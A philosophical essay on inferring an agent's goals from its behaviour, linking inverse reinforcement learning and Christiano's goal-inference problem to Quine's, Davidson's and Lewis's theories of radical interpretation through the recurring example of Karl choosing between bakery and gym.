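# Attributing goals to an observed policy when interpretation is underdetermined

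## From what a person does to what the person wants

Goal attribution is the inference from what an agent does to what the agent wants. People do this constantly. A bus driver who sees someone sprinting toward the stop, for example, infers that the runner wants to catch the bus. Philosophers study this inference as interpretation, and economists rely on it when they estimate preferences from purchases. Computer scientists have worked on it since about 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

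All of them face the same problem, because behaviour depends on goals, beliefs and errors together. Someone who walks past a chemist's may need nothing there, may think the shop has closed, or may have forgotten the prescription, and the walk looks the same in each case. The difference hardly matters to a spectator, but it matters a good deal when a machine watches a person in order to help, because a reminder is useful only if the person forgot.

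Early versions of such machines exist. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that observes a person's screen and produces statements about the person's preferences and intent, each with a degree of confidence. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious system, Tempo, which infers long-term life goals from screenshots. In their example, a person updates a spreadsheet, looks up school districts and texts a partner about moving to another city. The person may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a community where they no longer belong. The researchers hold that more data or better models cannot always determine which.

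### Policy, reward function, planner

A policy is a complete rule that gives what an agent does, or with what probability, in every situation the agent could meet, including situations that never come up. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and serves as the formal stand-in for the agent's goals. Between them stands the planner, the map from a reward function to a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases into the planner. With R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy, they write

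p(R) = π

We can observe only the right-hand side of the equation, the policy π. An observer who knows π perfectly still has one equation with two unknowns, like someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten.

An interpretation assigns goals, beliefs and sometimes errors to an agent. Philosophers usually speak of beliefs and desires, and computer scientists of planners and rewards, but these terms do not correspond exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a false belief as part of the planner, whereas a philosopher would list it alongside the desires.

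An interpretation is underdetermined when the evidence also fits others incompatible with it, even if one of them is the true one. Interpretation is indeterminate when no fact makes one of the competing interpretations the right one. The distinction goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, and *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* states it in much these terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* treats underdetermination as a limit on what anyone can know and indeterminacy as the absence of anything to know. For example, a detective who cannot tell which twin broke the window faces underdetermination. Whether a half-hearted wish was really a wish may be indeterminate, in which case more evidence would not settle the question.

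### Doing better than the person

The idea of amplifying a policy comes from *Capability amplification* (Christiano 2019), an essay that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano first posted in 2016. He asks how to build a strictly better policy A⁺ from a weak policy A, typically by running A many times and using far more computation. Suppose A is a question-answering program that cannot tell whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. It can answer how solubility is measured, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. Someone who asks A those smaller questions and compares the answers can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble. The starting policy can also be a person's, and Christiano suggested experiments that begin with a person thinking for an hour and coordinate many copies of that person's policy.

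Here "amplifying system" has a broader sense, covering any system that starts from a person's policy and tries to serve the goals that policy expresses more capably than the person does, whether or not it works by running copies. One example would be a program that manages someone's savings better than they could.

Calling one policy better than another requires a standard. In Christiano's essay, one policy is at least as good as another if we are at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise in practice. Nobody will dispute the standard in the salt and sugar example. A system that acts for a particular person has to get the standard from that person, and it has the person's policy to work from.

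Copying a person's policy is not enough, because the copy reproduces the person's mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A faithful copy of this person would buy cigarettes, and making the copy faster would not correct that. The paper points out that a model can predict the smoker very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. A good imitation of an expert surgeon would be useful, but copying cannot exceed the skill of the person copied. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer to learn a reward function when a system must outperform humans or cope with new surroundings.

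### The easy goal inference problem

Some of the difficulty might come from a shortage of data. Christiano set that part aside by posing what he called the easy goal inference problem. The solver gets unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano judged even this lenient version of the problem wide open.

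Nobody has such a table. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to bring fairly good prediction of human behaviour, and was concerned with what would remain unsolved. Prediction has improved but is still far from complete. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Chiron, on about a million individual decisions, then gave it part of a person's record and had it predict answers they had held back. Its mean accuracy across 29 domains was 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. Those decisions are mostly questionnaire answers and the like, whereas the lookup table covers everything a person would do after any history. In the easy problem, the whole table is given at the outset, so even perfect prediction cannot solve it.

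Christiano's argument for this starts from the fact that engineers normally judge a model by its accuracy. The most accurate model of a person reproduces the table exactly, so a system that acts on it only does what the person would have done. To do better, the system has to depart from the table at some entries and keep to it at others. It needs a model of the person's mistakes to identify which entries to depart from, and it will treat every other entry as an expression of what the person wants. So the model of mistakes is, in Christiano's phrase, "the main affair". Engineers can't train it in the usual way, because two models that agree on every action but disagree about which actions were mistakes are equally accurate.

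Christiano found that the error models in use were crude. Some added random noise to the observations of an expert's behaviour, while others assumed that the expert chose at random but favoured better actions. Christiano thought such models were good enough for driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational, but probably hopeless for designing a city or running a company. On this view, fully describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is unlikely to be any easier than fully describing their behaviour. Evolution offers a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, probably something like reproductive success, but few people would accept that as what they want.

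It seems that a system need not sort every mistake. An assistant could correct a few kinds that nobody disputes, such as slips of arithmetic, and leave the rest of the policy alone. Most useful assistants may work this way. But someone still has to pick out the undisputed kinds, because the table does not label them. Christiano also allowed that cognitive science might advance far enough to show that the question was never well defined, which would be indeterminacy. He prefers to let the human policy guide a process of deliberation instead of looking for goals underneath it.

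### Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines an interpreter who must work out from scratch what a person named Karl believes, desires and means. The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including what happens inside his body. Lewis asks how far those facts settle the matter, given common-sense principles about persons.

Suppose Karl goes to the bakery on nine evenings in ten and to the gym on the tenth. Every morning he says he will go to the gym. At least three interpretations fit what he says and does.

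Karl may want pastry, in which case he is pursuing his goal rather well. On this interpretation, he makes his morning announcement for show because people at breakfast like hearing it, and he occasionally spends an evening at the gym to keep it credible.

Karl may instead want to be fit but be weak-willed. Evans and colleagues model this with a standard formula, hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome at delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. In this example, k is 1 and d is measured in half-days. The pastry is worth 6 when he eats it, and the gym is worth 10, but its benefit arrives half a day after the visit. In the morning, the pastry is one half-day away and worth 6/2 = 3 to Karl, while the gym's benefit is two half-days away and worth 10/3, or about 3.3, so he sincerely says he will go to the gym. By evening, the pastry is worth 6 and the gym 10/2 = 5,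 so he goes to the bakery, except on the occasional evening when he isn't hungry.

Karl might instead want to be fit and have ordinary willpower, but believe that the gym shuts at seven when it actually shuts at ten. Each morning he expects to leave work in time, but on nine evenings in ten he gets out at half past seven and eats a pastry to console himself.

| Interpretation | What Karl wants | What goes wrong | What would help |
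|---|---|---|---|
| Pastry | Pastry | Nothing | Reserving his favourite before it sells out |
| Weak will | Fitness | Pastry within reach outweighs fitness later | A standing gym date with a friend |
| False belief | Fitness | He has the opening hours wrong | The right opening hours |

The last column shows why an amplifying system cannot choose an interpretation arbitrarily. If Karl is weak-willed and the system reserves pastries for him, it leads him away from his goal more efficiently than he could on his own.

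Evans and colleagues worked through cases like this with a simulated agent looking for a place to eat on a small grid. In one case, the agent takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. It may be avoiding the doughnut shop on the shorter route, or it may have been heading for a noodle shop that it wrongly believed was open. In another, the agent eats doughnuts twice and at the cafe once. A program that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. Without that allowance, the program inferred from the same three walks that the agent preferred doughnuts. The 0.59 figure also rises if the program initially assumes that odd choices are less likely to be due to chance, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions about error as well as on the walks.

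Karl has real counterparts too. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier reported on 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Several explanations fit that choice of contract, including a dislike of paying each time, a pushy salesman, or a deliberate attempt to commit oneself to exercise. But members also predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.17, and most of those explanations don't account for the gap. Two explanations fit all the findings. Members may have overrated their future self-control, or they may have overrated how efficiently they would fit exercise in. These closely resemble Karl's weak will and Karl's false belief.

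Asking Karl whether he is "trying to get fit" would not settle which of the three interpretations is right, because he would say yes under all of them, though under one he would say it for show. Tempo relies on similar self-reports. Its users describe themselves at the start and correct the goals it infers. In a week-long trial, 14 users rated the accuracy of those goals on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average was 1.25.

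The complete lookup table would reveal more than any number of ordinary evenings, because it includes what Karl would do in situations that have not happened. Suppose it shows that he would start going to the gym after reading the true opening hours on its door. The false-belief interpretation then becomes much more likely, although the sign might also have given a weak-willed Karl the push he needed, or deprived a Karl who talks for show of his excuse. If he would keep going to the bakery, the false belief looks unlikely and the other two interpretations remain. An interpreter could then look up whether Karl would sign a contract that fines him for every missed evening at the gym, but both a weak-willed Karl and one who cares enough about the show might well sign it.

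## Quine, Davidson and the principle of charity

In all three interpretations of Karl, we assume that we know what his words mean. When he says "gym" at breakfast, he means the gym. W. V. Quine asked what an interpreter could work out without that assumption. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist trying to translate a language no outsider had learned, without a dictionary or bilingual helper. He called this radical translation.

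A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how she would test it. Once she has identified the local words for yes and no, she can ask "Gavagai?" while pointing to another rabbit and then to an owl. The speaker says yes to the rabbit and no to the owl, which fits her guess.

Other guesses survive too. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit's head, so "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" fits every yes and no equally well. The linguist might try pointing to the ear and then to the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she has to translate "is the same as" first. If the local phrase means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the rabbit-part translation predicts a yes.

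Quine went beyond underdetermination and held that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its data, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation, unlike physics, is unsettled even once all the physical facts are fixed. Suppose two linguists accept the same complete physical theory and so agree on every physical fact. One translates the speaker as believing that theory too. The other translates the speaker as believing a different theory, which has the same observable consequences but which neither linguist finds credible. Both translations fit everything the speaker would ever say. Quine held that every real difference is a physical difference, and the linguists agree on all the physical facts, so he concluded that neither translation is the correct one.

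Whether translation is indeterminate depends largely on which physical facts bear on meaning. Quine counted only a speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour, which amount roughly to the spoken part of Christiano's lookup table. If he was right, even the complete table doesn't settle the translation, and nothing outside the table could. But someone who thinks that the workings of the speaker's brain also bear on what she means can accept that her behaviour underdetermines the translation and still deny that the translation is indeterminate. Lewis gives Karl's interpreter those facts about the brain.

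Quine accepted that people translate successfully in practice. His linguist will choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier. He also gave her the rule of thumb that if a draft translation has a whole village affirming contradictions, she has probably mistranslated "and" or "not", because bad translation is more likely than such widespread silliness.

Quine compared this rule to a principle of charity that Neil Wilson had proposed in 1959. Siantonas (2023), in a doctoral thesis on the principle, retells Wilson's example. Charles says that someone he calls Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused the ablative absolute and married Boudica. Nobody did all five. Wilson's principle selects the person who makes the most of Charles's statements true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. Jackman (2003),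 in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, points out that Wilson was explaining what makes a name refer to someone, while Quine was advising translators on how to avoid mistakes.

### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson replaced Quine's translator with an interpreter, who has to build a theory that gives the condition under which each sentence of the speaker's language is true. For a German speaker, the theory should imply that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.

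Davidson called this radical interpretation because the interpreter knows nothing in advance about what Kurt means or believes. She can observe his behaviour and surroundings. Davidson also assumes that she knows which sentences Kurt holds true, and when. This is a weaker assumption than it sounds, since we can often tell that two strangers on a train agree about something without understanding a word they say.

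Kurt holds "Es regnet" true partly because of what it means in his language and partly because of what he believes about the weather. If the interpreter knew either the meaning or the belief, she could infer the other, but she starts with neither. This is the same problem as p(R) = π, with belief and meaning as the two unknowns.

Davidson breaks the circle between belief and meaning by holding belief fixed. The interpreter assumes that Kurt, standing in the rain, believes that it is raining, and takes his "Es regnet" to mean that it is raining. She then checks this guess against other occasions and other sentences that use the same words. The assumption works like a prior probability in statistics, which weights the hypotheses before the data come in.

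The assumption is provisional, and the interpreter can attribute mistakes later. In Siantonas's example, a man across the room sees water running down the window on a cloudy day and says "Es regnet". Kurt, who is beside the window and can see that the water is condensation, contradicts him. By now the interpreter has good evidence of what the sentence means, so she can conclude that the first man is wrong about the weather.

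### Why charity is not a courtesy

In everyday use, charity means looking for a generous account of someone's motives. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a collection of his essays, says that he means something else. We can be generous or not once we have largely understood a person, but on his view charity is how we come to understand anyone, and there is no alternative policy that would also work. His argument has roughly these steps:

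1. A belief is about a particular thing only because of its place among other beliefs, many of which must be true.
2. In the plainest cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it, and an interpreter can identify that cause only as something that she responds to as well.
3. We have no concept of what people really believe apart from what the best interpretation would attribute to them.
4. So anything that has beliefs at all is largely coherent, and largely right about plain matters. A creature that nobody could interpret in this way has no beliefs.

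The first premise is plausible for a modest number of true beliefs. Someone who says there is milk in the fridge must know a few things about fridges, or we would have little reason to think he was talking about one. But Davidson once went so far as to suggest that nobody has ever really believed the earth is flat, since a person that wrong about the earth would not be thinking of the earth. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against three philosophers who believed the earth was flat, before the evidence against it was compelling. They knew that the earth was the thing under their feet, which seems to be enough for them to have been thinking of it. Davidson himself noted that the premise also establishes less than it appears to. To think that you see a snake, you must know that snakes have no legs, but this truth about what snakes are like doesn't imply that any exist.

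The first premise also has to allow for ordinary inconsistency. Jackman reports that critics such as Alvin Goldman think charity fails here, because we easily attribute false or even inconsistent beliefs to people. Davidson can accept most of this, because he treats coherence as a matter of degree. He says that as a person's coherence declines, what they believe becomes less definite.

Beliefs about one's surroundings depend on the second premise, which has trouble with regular mistakes. Jackman gives the example of a man who says "It's raining" whenever an air conditioner drips on his head. If the man's belief is about whatever causes it, his word "rain" also covers drips and he is never wrong, though most of us would say he often is. Jackman answers that charity applies to all of a person's commitments together and gives more weight to the firmly held ones. If the man would take back his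 remark on seeing the machine, he is more committed to rain coming from clouds than to the remark. This seems a good answer, though it makes the premise much less simple than it looked.

The third premise is the most open to doubt, because it turns a method for finding out what people believe into a claim about what believing is. Suppose someone keeps a brain in a vat and feeds it experiences just like those of ordinary life. Siantonas thinks it is natural to say that the brain has plenty of beliefs, many of them false, and argues that a theory built around truth, like Davidson's, has difficulty accommodating this. Davidson would ask what else we could mean by the brain's beliefs. One possible answer is that beliefs are states inside the head that store information and guide action, in which case a good interpreter could be wrong about them. Anyone who accepts that answer can still use charity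 in Quine's way, as a guide to what is likely. But then even the most charitable interpretation of Karl might be false, and a system that relied on it could serve the wrong goal.

### From beliefs to values

Davidson extended charity to desires in two essays. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), he adds desire as a third unknown alongside belief and meaning. The interpreter now observes which of two sentences a person would rather have true, still without knowing what either one means. Davidson argues that, with some help from decision theory, the interpreter could work out the person's beliefs, desires and meanings together from a large enough pattern of these preferences.

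The argument for charity is the same as before. We identify what people want by finding what in the world prompts their wants, and we can do this only by assuming that the same things would prompt broadly similar wants in us. Davidson adds that the interpreter has to match enough of the other person's values to her own to make sense of the remaining differences, and that this is not pretending to agree.

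"Judging Interpersonal Interests" (1986) separates two pressures on the interpreter. One is to find the other person's preferences consistent. If a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, we suspect that we have misunderstood him or that he has changed his mind. The other is to find preferences that agree with the interpreter's own. Davidson allows that preferences can perhaps differ more from the interpreter's than beliefs can before they stop making sense. He also thinks it is harder to understand someone who rejects our general principles than someone who disagrees about a particular act.

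Davidson uses this to explain how we compare one person's desires with another's. A woman is selling a house and wonders which of two buyers wants it more. One will pay more, and their incomes are similar, but treating that as a reason to sell to him already seems to be a value judgement. On Davidson's account, she had to relate both buyers' wants to her own to find out what they wanted, so she already has a basis for comparing them. He doesn't offer a formula for the hard cases.

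One worry is that the interpreter projects her own values onto everyone else. Davidson accepts that she reads her own standards into other people, but denies that this distorts anything, because she has no other way of finding out what they think. His reply is only as strong as that last claim, and one of his own examples makes it look risky to assume that other people are like oneself. Darwin took the people of Patagonia for brutes who communicated in grunts. In the 1880s a missionary, Thomas Bridges, found that their language was complex in construction and had a much larger vocabulary than anyone had suspected. Davidson takes the story from the writer Bruce Chatwin, and it fits his view that failure to find common ground is a sign of bad interpretation, but anyone who had relied on Darwin's interpretation would have had no warning that it was bad.

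In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer grants Davidson's whole account of the mind but concludes that it supports agreement only on a limited range of basic values, the ones we must attribute to people to see them as acting for reasons. We can easily interpret both Harry, who prefers ice cream, and Andy, who prefers pickled eels. Questions of fairness and justice are also fairly distant from these basic values, so people can disagree about them and still understand one another.

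Lillehammer seems right about this. Charity is weaker for wants because people in the same situation are less likely to share wants than beliefs. Nearly everyone near rain believes that it is raining, but not everyone near a plate of eels wants to eat them. Any interpreter can imagine wanting either pastry or fitness, so attributing either goal to Karl meets the minimum of agreement that Davidson's argument requires. Choosing the worthier goal uses charity as a tie-breaker, and Davidson's argument gives little support to that.

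### The man with a martini

Charity can also credit people with truths they had no way of learning. Richard Grandy showed this in 1973 with an example that Siantonas recounts. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man with a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but there is a philosopher with a martini out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wants as many of Paul's statements as possible to be true should take him to mean the man in the garden. But Paul doesn't know about this man, and is obviously talking about the one in front of him.

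Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead, under which we interpret other people by analogy with ourselves. In Paul's position, we would have no beliefs about the garden, and we might easily mistake a stranger for a philosopher. Grandy argues that a belief about someone requires a causal connection to that person, and Paul has none to the man outside.

Grandy's reason for the principle was practical. He thought we translate people mainly to predict what they will do, and we make those predictions by using ourselves as a model. Siantonas illustrates the point with a man who apparently wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. Even if the translation were correct, we would have no idea what he would do next.

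Under charity, every false belief that an interpretation attributes to a person counts against it. Under humanity, a false belief does not count against the interpretation if someone with that person's evidence would naturally have it, but a true belief that the person could not have acquired is a serious problem. Davidson moved some way towards humanity himself, saying that the easiest errors to allow for in others are those we might have made in their position. Lewis built versions of both principles into his account of interpretation.

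The principle of humanity has its own difficulty because it is unclear what it means to imagine being someone else. Davidson found the question "What would I prefer if I were you?" unintelligible, because the answer could be what I prefer now or what you prefer now. An interpreter can avoid this puzzle by asking which attitudes would make sense for someone with the other person's life and evidence. But she still has to judge what makes sense, and an interpreter who has never had a craving may misjudge people who have.

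### Fahrenheit and Centigrade

Interpreters can apply either principle carefully and still disagree. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to charity on this ground. If two equally charitable interpreters reach different interpretations of the same person, "the charitable interpretation" doesn't identify a particular interpretation.

Davidson expected such cases. When a speaker seems to have made a mistake, an interpreter may have to choose whether to explain it as confused reasoning, an unusual use of words or a factual error, and more than one theory may be correct. Unlike Quine, he did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning. He compared the choice to choosing between temperature scales. Water boils at 100 degrees Centigrade or 212 degrees Fahrenheit, but the two numbers do not conflict, and having two scales does not make temperature unreal.

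The comparison works well for one of his examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. One theory takes "Rome" to refer to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of Italian cities. Another takes "Rome" to refer to an area a hundred miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas a hundred miles south of Italian cities. The two changes cancel out, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is true on both theories.

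The analogy with temperature scales works less well for a woman who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by the word and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson held that no fact determines which interpretation is correct, yet her sentence "That emerald is blue" is true under the first and false under the second, whereas converting from Centigrade to Fahrenheit never makes a true report false. A defender of the analogy could reply that we must convert her meanings and beliefs together, and that the two complete interpretations then fit her behaviour equally well. That removes the contradiction, but a jeweller who receives her order for a blue stone must still choose whether to send an emerald or a sapphire.

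She would also presumably know which of the two she meant. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock made a related objection to Quine, that if meaning is indeterminate then so is what I mean by my own words, which I normally seem to know without studying my behaviour. Davidson can reply better than Quine, by saying that the woman does know what she means and that both interpretations are ways of recording it, though this is easier to believe about Rome than about the emeralds.

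Karl's case is like the emeralds, because each interpretation of him calls for a different kind of help.

### Karl under charity and humanity

Suppose an interpreter applies the principle of charity to Karl's wants as well as his beliefs. If Karl wants pastry, he has no false beliefs that we know of, and his choices are consistent. If he wants to be fit but is weak-willed, he sincerely predicts every morning that he will go to the gym, is wrong nine times in ten, and has changed his preference by the evening. If he wants to be fit but has the opening hours wrong, he is also wrong most mornings about when he will leave work. An interpreter who thinks pastry is as worth wanting as fitness will therefore decide that Karl wants pastry. One who values health much more highly has a reason to decide that he wants to be fit, but she needs to know how many false beliefs she may attribute to him in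 order to give him a better goal, and Davidson doesn't say.

Applying the principle of humanity requires some facts about Karl's life. Suppose the gym did close at seven until last year, and the old timetable is still on his fridge. Anyone who relied on it would have the hours wrong, and plenty of people who leave work too late for the gym would console themselves at the bakery. The principle of humanity then supports the interpretation on which Karl wants to be fit. An interpreter who relies on charity and tolerates a desire for pastry will still say that Karl wants pastry, because the fitness interpretation gives him a false belief about the hours, however good his reason for it.

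A different background gives the opposite result. Suppose there is no timetable, Karl grew up above the bakery, and his friends meet there most evenings. At breakfast his sister, a doctor, asks whether he is getting any exercise. Many people in his place would go to the bakery and tell her they were going to the gym, so the principle of humanity supports the interpretation that he wants pastry. A health-minded interpreter who relies on charity may still insist that he wants to be fit. Karl spends nine evenings in ten at the bakery in both stories, and an assistant that had watched only his evenings would not know about the timetable or the sister.

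## Lewis, decision theory and the assumption of rationality

Davidson wanted to know how an interpreter could come to understand someone, whereas David Lewis introduced Karl to ask what makes it true that Karl desires one thing and not another. Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact only to make that question vivid.

Lewis gives an interpreter the whole physical history of a person, Karl, and also what would have happened to him in other circumstances. Christiano's lookup table is only part of this information. From it she must work out three things: Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and what his sentences mean.

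Lewis assumes that two Karls who were physically exactly alike could not differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings. If the physical facts leave open what Karl wants, the question has no answer. Underdetermination and indeterminacy therefore coincide for Lewis's interpreter, because she has all the evidence there could be. An assistant that sees only some of Karl's behaviour has much less evidence, and may face both problems.

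The interpreter needs principles that connect physical facts to desires. Lewis takes these from common sense, which includes platitudes such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. He holds that these platitudes implicitly define "belief" and "desire", so a state that hardly conformed to them would not be a desire.

Lewis proposes six constraints. Four concern language and require, roughly, that Karl usually tries to speak the truth, that his sentences get their meanings by reasonably simple rules, that his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, and that his attitudes are the same whether expressed in his language or in ours. The other two, Rationalization and Charity, bear directly on his goals.

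Lewis was inclined to apply those two first and leave language until later. At that stage, Karl's breakfast announcement about the gym is one more piece of behaviour to explain, like his walk to the bakery. Lewis thought Davidson's method relied too much on what people say and too little on what they do.

### Rationalization and Charity

Under the Rationalization Principle, the interpreter should assign Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, the interpreter should assign him beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean bodily movement described in physical terms. The movement of Karl's fingers counts as behaviour, but his signing a cheque does not, because that description already attributes an intention to him.

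Lewis hoped to make the principle precise with decision theory. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each result is. The action Karl takes at a given moment should have an expected utility at least as high as that of any other action he could take.

Suppose it is half past seven, and Karl thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the gym has shut. A gym session is worth 10 to him, a pastry is worth 6, and standing outside a locked gym is worth nothing. Going to the gym has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than 6, so he goes to the bakery. He would also go to the bakery if he knew the gym was open but valued a session at only 4. Lewis also lets desires change over time, so Karl may instead be weak-willed and value the pastry more than the gym by evening. All three interpretations satisfy Lewis's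 principle of Rationalization.

Lewis's Principle of Charity is supposed to narrow down the possible interpretations. It says we should interpret Karl, his example subject, as believing what we think he ought to believe and desiring what we think he ought to desire. Lewis answers the complaint that this is only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

Under the simplest form of this principle, we would attribute our own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever the other constraints allowed it. Lewis preferred a version closer to Grandy's principle of humanity, which takes Karl's evidence and training into account.

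He then suggests a more exact form. Some single method of learning from evidence should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Some single set of basic values should produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs. Suppose we and Karl both care about health and comfort. We think the gym is open and want to go there. Karl has only the old timetable, thinks the gym is shut, and wants to go to the bakery. Karl's desire for this evening differs from ours, but the same basic values account for both.

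Lewis says "roughly" because training can also change a person's basic values. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for instance. We don't know from common sense exactly how training does this, so Lewis advises against applying the principle too strictly. His advice is sensible, but it weakens the principle where it would be most useful. If Karl's childhood above the bakery could have given him an unusual love of pastry, the fact that most of us care more about health is only weak evidence about what he wants.

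### Fit and humanity

Lewis kept revising this account for two decades, in a dozen or so papers and many letters. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) pieces together the later version, which has two parts that Lewis called principles of fit and principles of humanity. The principles of fit are more important and concern how beliefs and desires relate to evidence and behaviour. The principles of humanity limit what a person can sensibly be said to believe or want.

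The condition of fit uses two functions, P and U. P is a probability distribution over possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might have gone. P represents how plausible the person would find each world before receiving any evidence. U assigns each world a number for how desirable the person finds it. Given evidence e, the worlds that conflict with e have probability zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. P(w | e) is the resulting probability of world w.

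P and U fit a person if, for every possible course of evidence e, receiving e would lead the person to do something, b, such that

Σ P(w | b and e) U(w) ≥ Σ P(w | b′ and e) U(w)

for every alternative b′, where each sum runs over all worlds w. In words, whatever the person learned, he or she would then do something that looked at least as good as anything else available.

This is more demanding than asking for good reasons behind what Karl actually does, because it also covers evidence he never receives. Elliott gives the example of a man who is afraid of clowns. Part of having this fear is being disposed to run at the sight of a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never sees them. Similarly, if Karl wants to be fit and is only wrong about the gym's opening hours, he should be disposed to go once he reads the right hours on the door. If he would walk on to the bakery instead, that interpretation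 doesn't fit.

Fit also links the interpretations of Karl at different times. The interpreter has to treat his state after reading the sign as his earlier state plus what he learned from it, so she can't assign him new desires each evening to suit his behaviour. Lewis's simple model goes further and keeps U the same throughout a person's life. Lewis knew this was unrealistic, and it is particularly awkward for the weak-willed Karl, who prefers the gym at breakfast and the bakery by evening without having learned anything new.

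Even with these demands, Lewis expected fit to leave the interpretation badly underdetermined, mainly because an interpreter can make up for a strange desire with an equally strange belief. Suppose Karl's only basic desire is for saucers of mud, and he has always been certain that he will receive one in the afterlife for every pastry he eats. He would then buy pastries just as a pastry-lover does. Nothing he could observe in this life would count against his belief, so no evidence would make him behave differently. An interpreter could match any other pattern of behaviour by adjusting how much mud Karl believes each action earns.

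*Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, by Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, reports Williams's less comical interpretation, which is also hard to rule out. On this interpretation, a person gives very little credence to anything outside her immediate surroundings and does not care about it either.

The principles of humanity are there to exclude such interpretations. Elliott finds three kinds in Lewis's writings:

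- Some basic desires are unintelligible. Lewis's example is a craving for a saucer of mud that serves no further purpose.
- Some hypotheses are too implausible for a person to start out believing, which presumably includes the one about mud in the afterlife.
- Some contents are too contrived to be what anyone believes or wants. Lewis mentions a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

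The limit on contrived contents has the longest history. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost any consistent theory comes out true if we may give its words odd enough meanings. Lewis replied that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, and that a correct interpretation favours the natural ones. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds Lewis's defence of this reply convincing for language, but doubts that it extends to thought unless thoughts are structured like sentences. Elliott considers the issue a distraction from the rest of Lewis's theory.

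All of these limits are presumptions that evidence can override, which matters because some people do crave earth, a condition called pica. For Lewis, the principle of humanity mainly helps choose between interpretations that fit equally well. It easily favors a desire for pastry over a desire for mud, but it helps much less in choosing between pastry and fitness, because both are ordinary things to want.

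### Ties that Lewis accepted and one that he did not

Lewis's 1974 paper distinguishes several ways in which Karl's mind or language might be indeterminate. Quine's rabbit example had convinced Lewis that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what their parts mean. This kind of indeterminacy matters little to someone who only wants to know what Karl wants.

Lewis also accepted that no interpretation may satisfy all the constraints perfectly. Several compromises between them may then be equally reasonable. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The weak-willed Karl seems quite similar. One interpreter might take Karl's morning desires as what he really wants and treat his evenings as lapses. Another might do the reverse, and there may be no fact about which of them is right.

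Lewis refused to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly, unless they differed only over the parts of sentences. Nobody had produced a convincing example. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed such a tie, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

Lewis calls this a credo, and it is not an argument. No example could count against it, because he would treat any example as a sign that a constraint was missing. It is still a reasonable attitude if we are more confident that Karl has definite desires than that we have listed everything that determines them. For somebody trying to help Karl, though, the credo gives a reason to keep looking for constraints but doesn't help her decide what to do in the meantime.

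### Getting beliefs and desires out of preferences

Suppose you can bet on a coin landing heads or tails, for the same prize. If you prefer to bet on heads, you presumably think heads is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses this example to show how a preference can reveal a belief. A representation theorem extends this inference to a whole system of preferences.

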